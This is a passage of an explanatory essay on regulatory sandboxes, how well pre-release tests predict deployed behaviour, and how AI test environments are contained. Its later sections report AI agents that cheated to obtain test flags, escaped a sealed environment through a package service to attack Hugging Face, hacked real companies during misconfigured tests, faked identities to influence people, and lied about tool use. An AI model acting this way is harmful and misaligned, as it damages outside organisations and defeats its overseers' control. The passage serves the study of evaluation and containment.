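To get the better-known 80%, the accepted group would have to be about 86% strong.

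With 24 acceptances and 45 rejections, these shares mean that the FCA accepted about two-thirds of the strong applicants and only 15% of the weak ones. The FCA says that it doesn't focus on whether a business model is commercially viable, which makes such sharp sorting less likely. But a finished product, a testing plan and a partner bank make a firm more likely both to be accepted and to survive. If the FCA sorted less well, and strong firms made up only 50% of the accepted group, selection would explain about 10 of the 19 points, and the rest would be due to the sandbox or chance.

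With groups of 24 and 45, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 41 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the FCA's help may not have caused it. The FCA acknowledges that it can't know how each firm would have fared without that help.

### Two studies of the same firms

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, found a way to avoid comparing firms that got in with firms that didn't. The FCA admitted its first five groups at different dates between November 2016 and April 2019. At any given time, some firms had already entered and others were going to enter later. The researchers compared the two, using 56 firms and quarterly records from 2014 to mid-2019. In simplified form, they estimated

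y(f, t) = β · entered(f, t) + θ(f) + τ(t) + error.

Here y measures the capital that firm f raised in quarter t, and "entered" switches from 0 to 1 when the firm joins the sandbox. θ(f) accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as a talented founder, and τ(t) accounts for anything that affected all the firms in that quarter, such as an investment boom. β is the remaining change in y associated with entering the sandbox.

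They found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entry and were about 50% more likely to raise any in a given quarter. The average chance was only 6.1% per quarter, so the 50% increase amounts to 3.1 percentage points. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* document repeats the 15% and 50% figures without the base rate.

The 15% estimate depends partly on the unit of currency, so it isn't a true percentage. This is because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and Cornelli and colleagues kept those quarters in the analysis by using the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. If both figures were literally correct, the average funding round would have shrunk by about a quarter.

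The staggered design accounts well for permanent differences between firms, because every firm in the main comparison eventually entered the sandbox. It accounts less well for timing. A firm applies when its product is ready to test, which may also be when it would have gone to investors anyway. It might also delay seeking investment until the FCA has accepted it. Cornelli and colleagues raise both possibilities, but they found that a firm's entry date had little to do with its age or whether it already had revenue. They also got nearly the same result for funding when they matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 others of similar age, location and industry. They caution, however, that entry was not random.

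Their survival figures resemble the FCA's. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with about 60% of the matched firms. The staggered design doesn't reduce selection bias in these figures, because they compare firms inside the sandbox with firms outside it.

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to separate the sandbox's effect on start-ups from its selection of good ones. They paired each sandbox start-up with an outside start-up from the same industry and founding year. They then used one variable for whether a firm ever got into the sandbox, which should matter if the sandbox mainly picks good firms, and another for whether it had entered yet, which should matter if the sandbox makes firms better.

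The 38 sandbox firms in the researchers' funding data raised money in 17.4% of quarters, against 12.8% for their partners outside the sandbox. The sandbox firms' own rate fell from 19.6% of quarters before entry to 16.2% afterwards. After adjusting for age, location, industry and date, the researchers found no significant change on entry in either funding or firm size. They got similar results when they compared sandbox firms only with one another, a method close to the one Cornelli and colleagues had used.

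Two careful teams studied many of the same firms and disagreed about whether entering a sandbox helped them. Hellmann and colleagues think this may be partly because the teams' equations handled features such as a firm's age differently. Their own sample is also so small that they could have missed a moderate benefit. Both studies still suggest the same limit on using participation as evidence about a product. Sandbox firms may do better than others, but an unknown and possibly large part of the reason is that they were better firms to begin with.

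### Who else benefits?

A firm's funding and survival don't measure consumer safety. An investor may like a lender because its customers find its loans hard to escape, and a firm can survive for years while selling people insurance they don't need. Testing whether sandboxes protect the public would require comparing complaints, losses and refunds for products that went through one with those for similar products that didn't, preferably several years after launch, and none of these studies did this.

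The evidence of wider benefits comes mostly from the second half of Hellmann and colleagues' paper. When a start-up entered the sandbox, other people tended to found more high-growth companies in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more companies outside the sandbox raised money after a year. One explanation is that firms copy what the regulator has accepted. Hellmann and colleagues cite a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who started a similar platform afterwards could expect the regulator to accept the same method.

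These results are at most suggestive, because the link was statistically significant in only some of the quarters examined and the data covered only about 20 industries. The method controls for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affect all of them at once, but a boom in one industry could still increase both sandbox applications and start-ups.

Allen would probably not be persuaded even if the link were firm. She argues that research on sandboxes measures innovation and then assumes that innovation is good for the public. She also worries that officials who chose a firm, helped it design its test and want it to succeed may come to see its product as the firm does. She cites Sarro's work on Canadian securities regulators, who ran sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. In his account, they tended to act on risks only when the risks resembled familiar ones,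 or after consumers had suffered serious and public harm. They also kept using their special sandbox arrangements long after the platforms had nominally left.

Defenders of sandboxes have a good answer to some of this criticism. Allen's main complaint is that sandboxes relax rules that protect people, but the most common tool in the first year of the FCA's sandbox was the restricted authorisation, for which a firm still had to meet the FCA's conditions in proportion to the test. A harmful product also does less damage if it reaches a few hundred customers with guaranteed refunds than if it goes straight on general sale. Failures are informative even in a skewed sample. If a well-prepared volunteer can't make its transfers arrive on time, other firms will probably struggle too.

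Her best reply is that much of this doesn't require a sandbox. She quotes a 2019 report by a United Nations office and a Cambridge research centre, which concluded that regulators could use cheaper advice offices to settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests, without a live trial. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for that report had badly underestimated what their sandboxes would cost to run. Her reply seems right for questions about what a rule means, but it is less convincing for questions about how a product behaves with real customers, like the ones the digital-currency trials answered.

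Firms told the consultancy Deloitte, in interviews that Hellmann and colleagues quote, that admission to the sandbox had raised their credibility with investors and customers. Investors who know what the FCA checked may be right to find admission reassuring. But customers may mistake it for a safety certificate, although the FCA admitted the firm to find out how its product would work.

### AI sandboxes in law

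The European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose, requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox for AI. The original deadline was August 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox by that May. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments published in July, moved the deadline back by a year.

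The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What should be in place |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | At least one working AI regulatory sandbox for each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws |

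A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will therefore have four months before the first set of high-risk rules applies. A six-month trial like the FCA's wouldn't finish in time.

The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, follows the British model in several respects. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, the trial has a time limit, and the authority gives guidance and can stop the test if there is no way to reduce a serious risk. Countries may share a sandbox, and the EU's AI Office may set up its own for certain systems. The firm remains liable for any damage it does to other people, but if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act.

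These terms will affect who applies. The Regulatory Review reports a concern that liability may deter developers, and that small firms may lack the legal expertise to take part even though they pay no fee. If so, the trials will include fewer of the products most likely to hurt someone and fewer of the small companies that the law is particularly meant to help.

The rules on publication could distort the record more. At the end of a trial, the authority writes an exit report, which the firm can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. The public sees the report only if the firm and the authority both agree. Suppose 20 firms finish, 12 with good reports and 8 with bad ones. If 10 of the firms with good reports agree to publish but only 1 of those with bad reports does, readers will see good results in 10 of 11 trials, or 91%, when the true share is 60%. The Act partly makes up for this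 by requiring each authority to publish an annual report on its results, or an abstract of it, including incidents and lessons learned. How much this helps will depend on the detail in those publications.

Under Article 57 of the Act, a sandbox "may include" testing in real-world conditions, but it doesn't have to. Other articles set the terms for such testing. A new one, *Article 60a*, covers real-world tests of AI in products under a particular group of EU safety laws, including those on cars and aircraft, and requires the tests to comply with those laws too. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the provisions that widened access to testing took effect on 2 August 2026. A firm in the EU could therefore be allowed to test on real people before its country has a sandbox, or go through a sandbox without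 testing on anyone.

EU governments are also trying to make their sandboxes more alike. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a recommendation, which Divissenko describes as non-binding, on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states agreed on common principles on 4 December. Experience in finance suggests that cross-border trials will be hard to arrange. When an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test in several countries at once, 38 applied, nine passed the assessments and two reached a live test.

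Outside the EU's scheme, Britain and Norway have run AI sandboxes that concentrate on privacy law. The FCA's trials of automated advice are among the closest precedents for testing an AI agent, because the software did a complete job for a real customer. But the published measures of success mostly concern the firms. According to a more recent version of the ScaleUp Institute's page, 60% of firms that completed testing had "made positive progress", which could mean winning funding, finding a partner, launching a product or gaining industry recognition.

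Allen thinks governments should be wary of extending regulatory sandboxes to AI at all. She argues partly that generative AI isn't useful enough to justify loosening rules for it, citing errors such as a model's failure to count the letters in "strawberry". This argument is now weak because AI systems have improved so much since then. Her point about volunteers doesn't depend on it, and applies to AI companies' own trials as much as to a regulator's.

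### Early-access users are volunteers too

Developers often release an AI agent to a limited group before its general release. These early-access users have usually asked for it. They tend to be interested in the technology, know roughly what mistakes the agent makes, and tolerate them. The finance director considering the invoice agent may hear that 200 firms used it for three months with few complaints.

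Suppose there are two kinds of firm. In a tidy one, where every invoice has a matching order, the agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong. In a messy one, where half the orders are in someone's email, it gets 1 in 100 wrong. If 90% of early-access firms are tidy, but only 30% of the firms that eventually buy the agent are, and all of them handle similar numbers of invoices, the error rates will be

- early access: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%
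- general sale: 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 1% = 0.73%.

The agent's error rate has nearly quadrupled, although the agent itself hasn't changed. A firm with 1,000 invoices a month would go from about two wrong payments to about seven. If early users also correct half of the mistakes without reporting them, the developer will see an error rate of under 0.1%, and the true rate on general sale will be more than seven times as high.

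When the developer knows what distinguishes the two groups, it can correct for the difference by measuring the error rate separately in tidy and messy firms. It then weights each rate by that kind of firm's share of the eventual market, much as the researchers who tested cars in hostile traffic weighted their crashes. But 200 early-access firms would include only 20 messy ones. Messy firms that volunteer may also differ from those that don't, perhaps because they have just hired someone to sort out their records.

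Choosing firms by lottery would make it easier to measure the agent's effect. If 600 suitable firms are on the waiting list and the developer can support 200, it can draw lots and then compare the rates of wrong payments, late fees and successful frauds in the 200 firms that got the agent with those in the 400 still waiting. The agent would probably be the cause of any large difference, because the firms were picked at random. A regulator with more eligible applicants than places could do the same, which would be much more informative than comparing the firms it accepted with those it rejected.

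All 600 firms would still be volunteers, but many eventual users of business software will receive the agent in an automatic update to their accounting package, without having chosen it. To learn about these users, the developer could invite a random sample of the package's customers, pay them to take part, and record who refuses and why. If a bookkeeper declines because her ledger is too disorganized, for example, the developer learns about a condition the agent will encounter at launch.

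## Do test results predict what happens after release?

Even with a lifelike ledger and randomly chosen users, a test may forecast open use badly. To find out, someone has to write down what the test predicts, release the system, measure the same thing again and compare the two. Predictive validity is how well test results forecast what people measure after release. A test can have it at three levels:

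- *Ranking.* The test puts systems in the right order when they face the same conditions.
- *Direction.* The test correctly predicts whether a failure will become more or less common once a new version replaces the old one.
- *Rate.* The test predicts how often the failure will happen.

Suppose a firm already uses an invoice agent and is considering a newer version. It runs both in a mock company, and their wrong payments per 1,000 invoices compare with real use as follows:

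| Setting | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mock company | 4 | 2 |
| Real invoices, same work as before | 10 | 6 |
| Real invoices, after the firm adds foreign suppliers | 16 | 12 |

The mock company test ranks the agents correctly, because the new one makes fewer mistakes whatever the work. If the work stays the same, the test also correctly predicts the direction of change, since wrong payments fall from 10 to 6. But firms tend to give a better agent harder jobs. If this firm adds its foreign suppliers to the agent's work, wrong payments rise from 10 to 12 after the upgrade, even though the new agent is still better. The predicted rate of 2 is far too low in both cases.

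A firm deciding whether to stop having a person approve each payment needs to know the agent's error rate, because its losses depend on how many mistakes get through. The ranking may be enough if the firm is only choosing between two products.

### Crash ratings and real injuries

Euro NCAP, a European programme, crashes new cars in a laboratory and awards them stars for how well they protect the people inside. Lie (2002), of the Swedish National Road Administration, compared these ratings with injuries in real collisions between two cars. Comparing the two cars in the same crash removes much of the effect of how violent the crash was. If x₁ is the number of crashes with injuries in both cars, x₂ the number with injuries only in the rated car, and x₃ the number with injuries only in the other car, the rated car's relative risk is

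(x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃).

If there were 40 crashes of the first kind, 30 of the second and 60 of the third, the relative risk would be 70/100, meaning the risk was 30% lower in the rated car. A heavier car protects its own occupants but increases the risk to those in the other car, so researchers who use this method also have to account for weight.

Lie found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, measured by severe and fatal injuries. The risk of minor injury did not differ significantly between the two groups. The link may also have been weaker for individual models than for groups of cars. The ratings therefore ranked groups of cars correctly for severe and fatal injuries, but they did not predict injury rates.

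This is a good result for a laboratory test, and it probably helped that the claim was narrow. A crash test covers only what happens to people after their car hits something, and metal bends in much the same way in a laboratory as on a road. Even so, Lie regarded crash tests as an early indication and thought data from real accidents were more valid once a car had been on sale for some time.

### Waymo's road record and the closed freeway lanes

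An automated car also has to avoid crashes, which depends on far more than how its body holds up in one. Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles that its robotaxis drove without a human driver through June 2026. The robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 182 instead of 1,023. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

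The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. It also found 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 4% higher than human drivers'.

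These studies measure how the cars performed, not how well anyone predicted that performance. Waymo decides whether to release new software by checking it against internal criteria, and it treats the road record as a later check on that process. Some of its predictions have not yet been checked against that record. In one study, Waymo ran its software through simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant effect on deaths.

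The 82% figure also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway roadworks six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported a total of at least 13 such incidents by June, when Waymo issued a recall. A robotaxi recall can simply mean a software update, which Waymo began on 16 June, according to the recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

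The update did not end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo from its freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a state official who noted that these incidents followed corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo then stopped all freeway driving in the United States. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

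These incidents don't contradict the 82% reduction. They happened on roads that the comparison excludes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn ones. Even if 13 incidents before the June recall had each injured someone, and Waymo had counted them, the reduction would have been about 81%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles barely changes when a car does badly in one uncommon situation, but that situation may be the only one that matters to someone repairing a closed freeway lane. Designers can also easily leave it out of a test, as Mcity's researchers did in their short list for slow shuttles.

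A software fix also involves a prediction. When Waymo updated its cars in June, it was in effect predicting that they would stay out of closed lanes. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), regulators are investigating whether another update, from late 2025, failed to make the cars wait behind school buses whose red lights were flashing. By the time most of these violations occurred, Waymo had already said that the fix was in place.

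### OpenAI's replayed conversations

To measure predictive validity directly, a developer has to fix a forecast before looking at the outcome. Researchers at OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied four releases in the GPT-5 series. Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
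2. They delete everything that came afterwards and have the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, a model that labels replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

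The new model therefore receives the questions people asked, in their own words and after the same earlier messages, so testers don't have to guess which questions will cause trouble.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool. All were rare. The real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies.

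Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its software and registered a new set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Did it predict the direction?

The researchers compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had provoked bad replies. This test covers only forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

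Thirteen cases is a small sample, and one subject accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. Deployment simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five cases, three of which concerned extremism. The challenging prompts had drawn no extremist replies from any of the four models, so that method predicted no change each time, which counted as a miss. This is still an advantage for deployment simulation, because the ordinary traffic it replays contained something the hand-picked prompts had missed. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, while random guessing would be right about 7 times.

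A test can correctly predict that a rate will rise but be far off on how much. In the simulated replay, the rate of extremism roughly doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies. The real rate went up about 18 times, from 0.1 to 2.0. These rates also depend on very few conversations, since 2.0 per 100,000 is about four in a sample of 200,000.

### Did it predict the rate?

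Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This doesn't show that the forecasts were close to the real rates, because correlation only measures whether high forecasts go with high rates. A forecaster who always predicted one-fifth of the true rate would get a perfect score of 1. The correlation is also high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every version. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation was about 0.88 for the forecasts, and repeating the real rates of GPT-5.2, the release before it, would have given about 0.87.

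"No change" is therefore the forecast to beat, and deployment simulation did not beat it overall. It was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the real counts, which gives common behaviours the most influence. The largest success and the largest failure, in the first two rows below, almost cancelled out:

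| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate ("no change") | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The method forecast that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far people can currently rely on the method.

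Deployment simulation had a smaller error than predicting "no change" for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Some of this difference is inevitable, because predicting "no change" is already fairly accurate when rates change little. A developer also can't know beforehand which behaviours will fall into which group. For now, it seems safer to treat a large predicted shift as a reason to investigate than to plan around the predicted number.

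The method can also find new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that the automated audit would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues estimate the detection limit at roughly 1 in 35,000, assuming that their audit notices anything that happens at least ten times. Their evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour.

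### Errors from the environment and errors from the inputs

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the real service or because people's conversations change. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own later conversations. Write r(5.4) for GPT-5.4's real rate of some behaviour, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate on its own replayed openings, and r(5.4→5.2) for the forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

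r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The first factor on the right is the error from the test environment. The model and the source of the openings are the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the test setup. The second factor is the error from the inputs, because only the source of the openings differs. The two errors can offset each other. If the test setup halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

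The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what serves users, and they have since corrected this. That is encouraging because a software mismatch is easier to fix than uncertainty about what users will ask next month, which nobody can fully predict.

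The inputs still matter. Typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues drew openings from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Did the model recognise the replay?

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from real use or from a test. It identified about 99% or more of ordinary test transcripts as tests, often because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file with a name like "solution". It also mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or doing homework.

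The researchers used two other measures of evaluation awareness: how often the model's reasoning stated that someone was testing its alignment, and how often the model reasoned about the people or systems overseeing it. It reasoned about its overseers in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the replay's rates were within 2.6 times those of real use.

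### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot can answer a replayed question without using other systems. Replaying an agent's task is harder because each step depends on what its tools return, and the files or accounts it would have found may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased agent live tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, supply the tool results while GPT-5.5 did the work. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulating model four aids:

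- the original session, so that a command the old model had also run could get the same result, including any temporary failure
- the code as it stood at that moment, in an isolated container where it could actually run many of the commands
- a searchable store of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated continuations for realism. The simulated ones had a win rate of 11.6% without these aids and 49.5% with all four. A different judge might have noticed more differences, because the researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this one. They also used only sessions for which they had the complete code.

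GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour in these sessions were similar to its real rates, which is evidence that the environment worked. Williams and colleagues give forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no real rates to compare them with, so it is still an open question whether tool simulation can predict the behaviour of a new agent.

Simpler simulations leave out more. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one for customer-service agents. Tools that only looked things up could stay live, but any tool that changed something returned an invented reply in the right format, so an invoice agent tested this way would never have made a payment, even in a mock bank. Batches of 100 conversations took under ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls, which made the method useful for catching faults early. It did not test delays, lasting records or side effects.

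### Where replay stops working

Each replay covers a single reply. In early experiments with chat, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. Agents are likely to be different. Their mistakes can build up, and replays don't capture this because each one starts from the ledger that the old agent or a bookkeeper left.

The chat results also cover only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI excluded business accounts, API traffic, and any conversation with an attached file. Invoices mostly arrive as attachments in business software, so the accuracy figures for chat are weak evidence about an agent that pays them.

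A new kind of product has no past conversations to replay. The four releases were similar models in the same chat service, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If a chatbot is newly able to send money, its old conversations will contain few attempts to trick it into doing so. A replay of a million conversations will also usually miss a disaster that happens once in ten million.

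A less obvious weakness is that the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured result, so comparing the two cannot expose an error that affects both equally. Suppose the true rate of some harm is 40 per 100,000 replies both in the replay and after release, and the graders miss half of it. The forecast and the measured rate are both 20, so the forecast looks perfect even though users see twice as much harm as is reported. To detect dishonest behaviour, the graders also rely on reading the model's reasoning, so they would miss more if future models reasoned less openly.

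People outside an AI laboratory can make rougher forecasts of this kind using public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. With the WildChat conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

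The finance director may be able to do better than that with her own records. She could have the agent process last quarter's invoices in a copy of the ledger as it stood when each invoice arrived, and record its rate of wrong payments as a forecast. The bookkeeper's error rate over the same period would be her "no change" forecast. Once the agent starts work, bank records and suppliers' complaints will reveal many of its mistakes, so she won't have to rely on the test's grader again.

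She would need more than a month of results to judge the forecast, however. Even if a forecast of 6 wrong payments in 1,000 invoices is exactly right, chance alone could produce anywhere from 2 to 11 in the first month. The agent's developer should have a longer record, and she could ask to compare its forecasts for earlier versions with the error rates it measured after their release.

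## Keeping a test from harming the outside world

When a firm's developers replay last quarter's invoices in a copy of the ledger, they put nobody outside the firm at risk. Using live networks, real money and real people makes a test more informative, but it also lets the test's failures affect outsiders. Containment means the measures that keep a test's effects inside its boundary. For the invoice agent, these measures include the simulated bank and could include a mail server that delivers only to the mock company's own addresses.

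The connections that make a test realistic are often the ones that let it cause harm. If the agent can email real suppliers, its developers learn how suppliers answer, but a supplier may act on a false message. If the developers cut the connection, they have to write the replies themselves. Even the choice of an email address can involve this tradeoff. Internet standards reserve address endings such as ".test", so an invented supplier with such an address can't turn out to be a real business, but an agent that sees the ending has a strong clue that it is in a test. The developers can avoid this problem by buying an ordinary-looking address and using it only for the mock supplier. With most other connections, they have to give up some realism to get more containment.

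### A fence and a network boundary

Engineers can work out how strong a test track's fence must be from the car's weight and top speed, and they can inspect the fence by walking around it. The car doesn't look for gaps, and a fence that holds this year's car will probably also hold next year's model.

A technical sandbox's boundary is software that an agent inside can examine. The agent usually needs a few shared services, such as a store of software packages, and each is a possible way out. It can try thousands of approaches overnight. It may escape without intending to, because an agent that can't find a file may try everything within reach. A boundary that held one model may fail against a more capable successor. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), by September AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test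 environments.

Testers often also make the agent more dangerous by turning off filters and monitoring that protect the public after release, so that they can measure the most it can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test run with and without the instructions and software that surround the company's models in ChatGPT. Including these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

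### Connected by mistake

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during tests of hacking ability. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, called the flag.

Anthropic published its first report on such incidents on 30 July. It had told three Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, knew about it.

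Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and was installed on 15 outside systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

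Anthropic's first search had missed the fourth incident, which was the earliest, dating from January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, although a Claude model may overlook some of the same things as the Claude models it is checking.

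In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It later also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task).

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline. But keeping them offline would have protected the victims without fixing the recklessness. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe, and it learned about the problem from an accident that harmed outsiders.

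Irregular's environments caused problems for other developers too. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). As before, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and internet access was open by mistake. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Meta was also affected. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks such cases on his blog, quotes OpenAI's account of another test at Irregular in which a model attacked a real website because of a shared name.

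### Breaking out, and going too far with permission

OpenAI's July incident was different because the environment was supposed to be sealed and the agents broke out. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents working on separate tasks used this service to exchange messages, and some of them exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they thought it might hold answers to their test. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

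The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the flag, so they kept going, sometimes for days. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a third kind of failure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to learn what an attacker could do with the models. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to the institute's breakdown, quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the worst episode, Mythos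 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes between agents that escape and agents that misuse access they were given. Stronger isolation would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, which had deliberately left a connection open. A tester who needs an open connection has to limit what the agent can do through it.

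One compromise is to let agents read stored copies of web pages but send nothing out. OpenAI now restricts its riskiest work to a service of this kind. Such a service still needs checking, because in May agents used the company's earlier web service to create material on Hugging Face's live site.

### Checking that the boundary holds

A simple check would probably have been enough in the tests Irregular ran. Before an exercise, testers can run a small program on the agent's machine that tries to contact an outside server they control. If the message arrives, the machine is online, even if it is documented as offline. Anthropic says that careful checks like this would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

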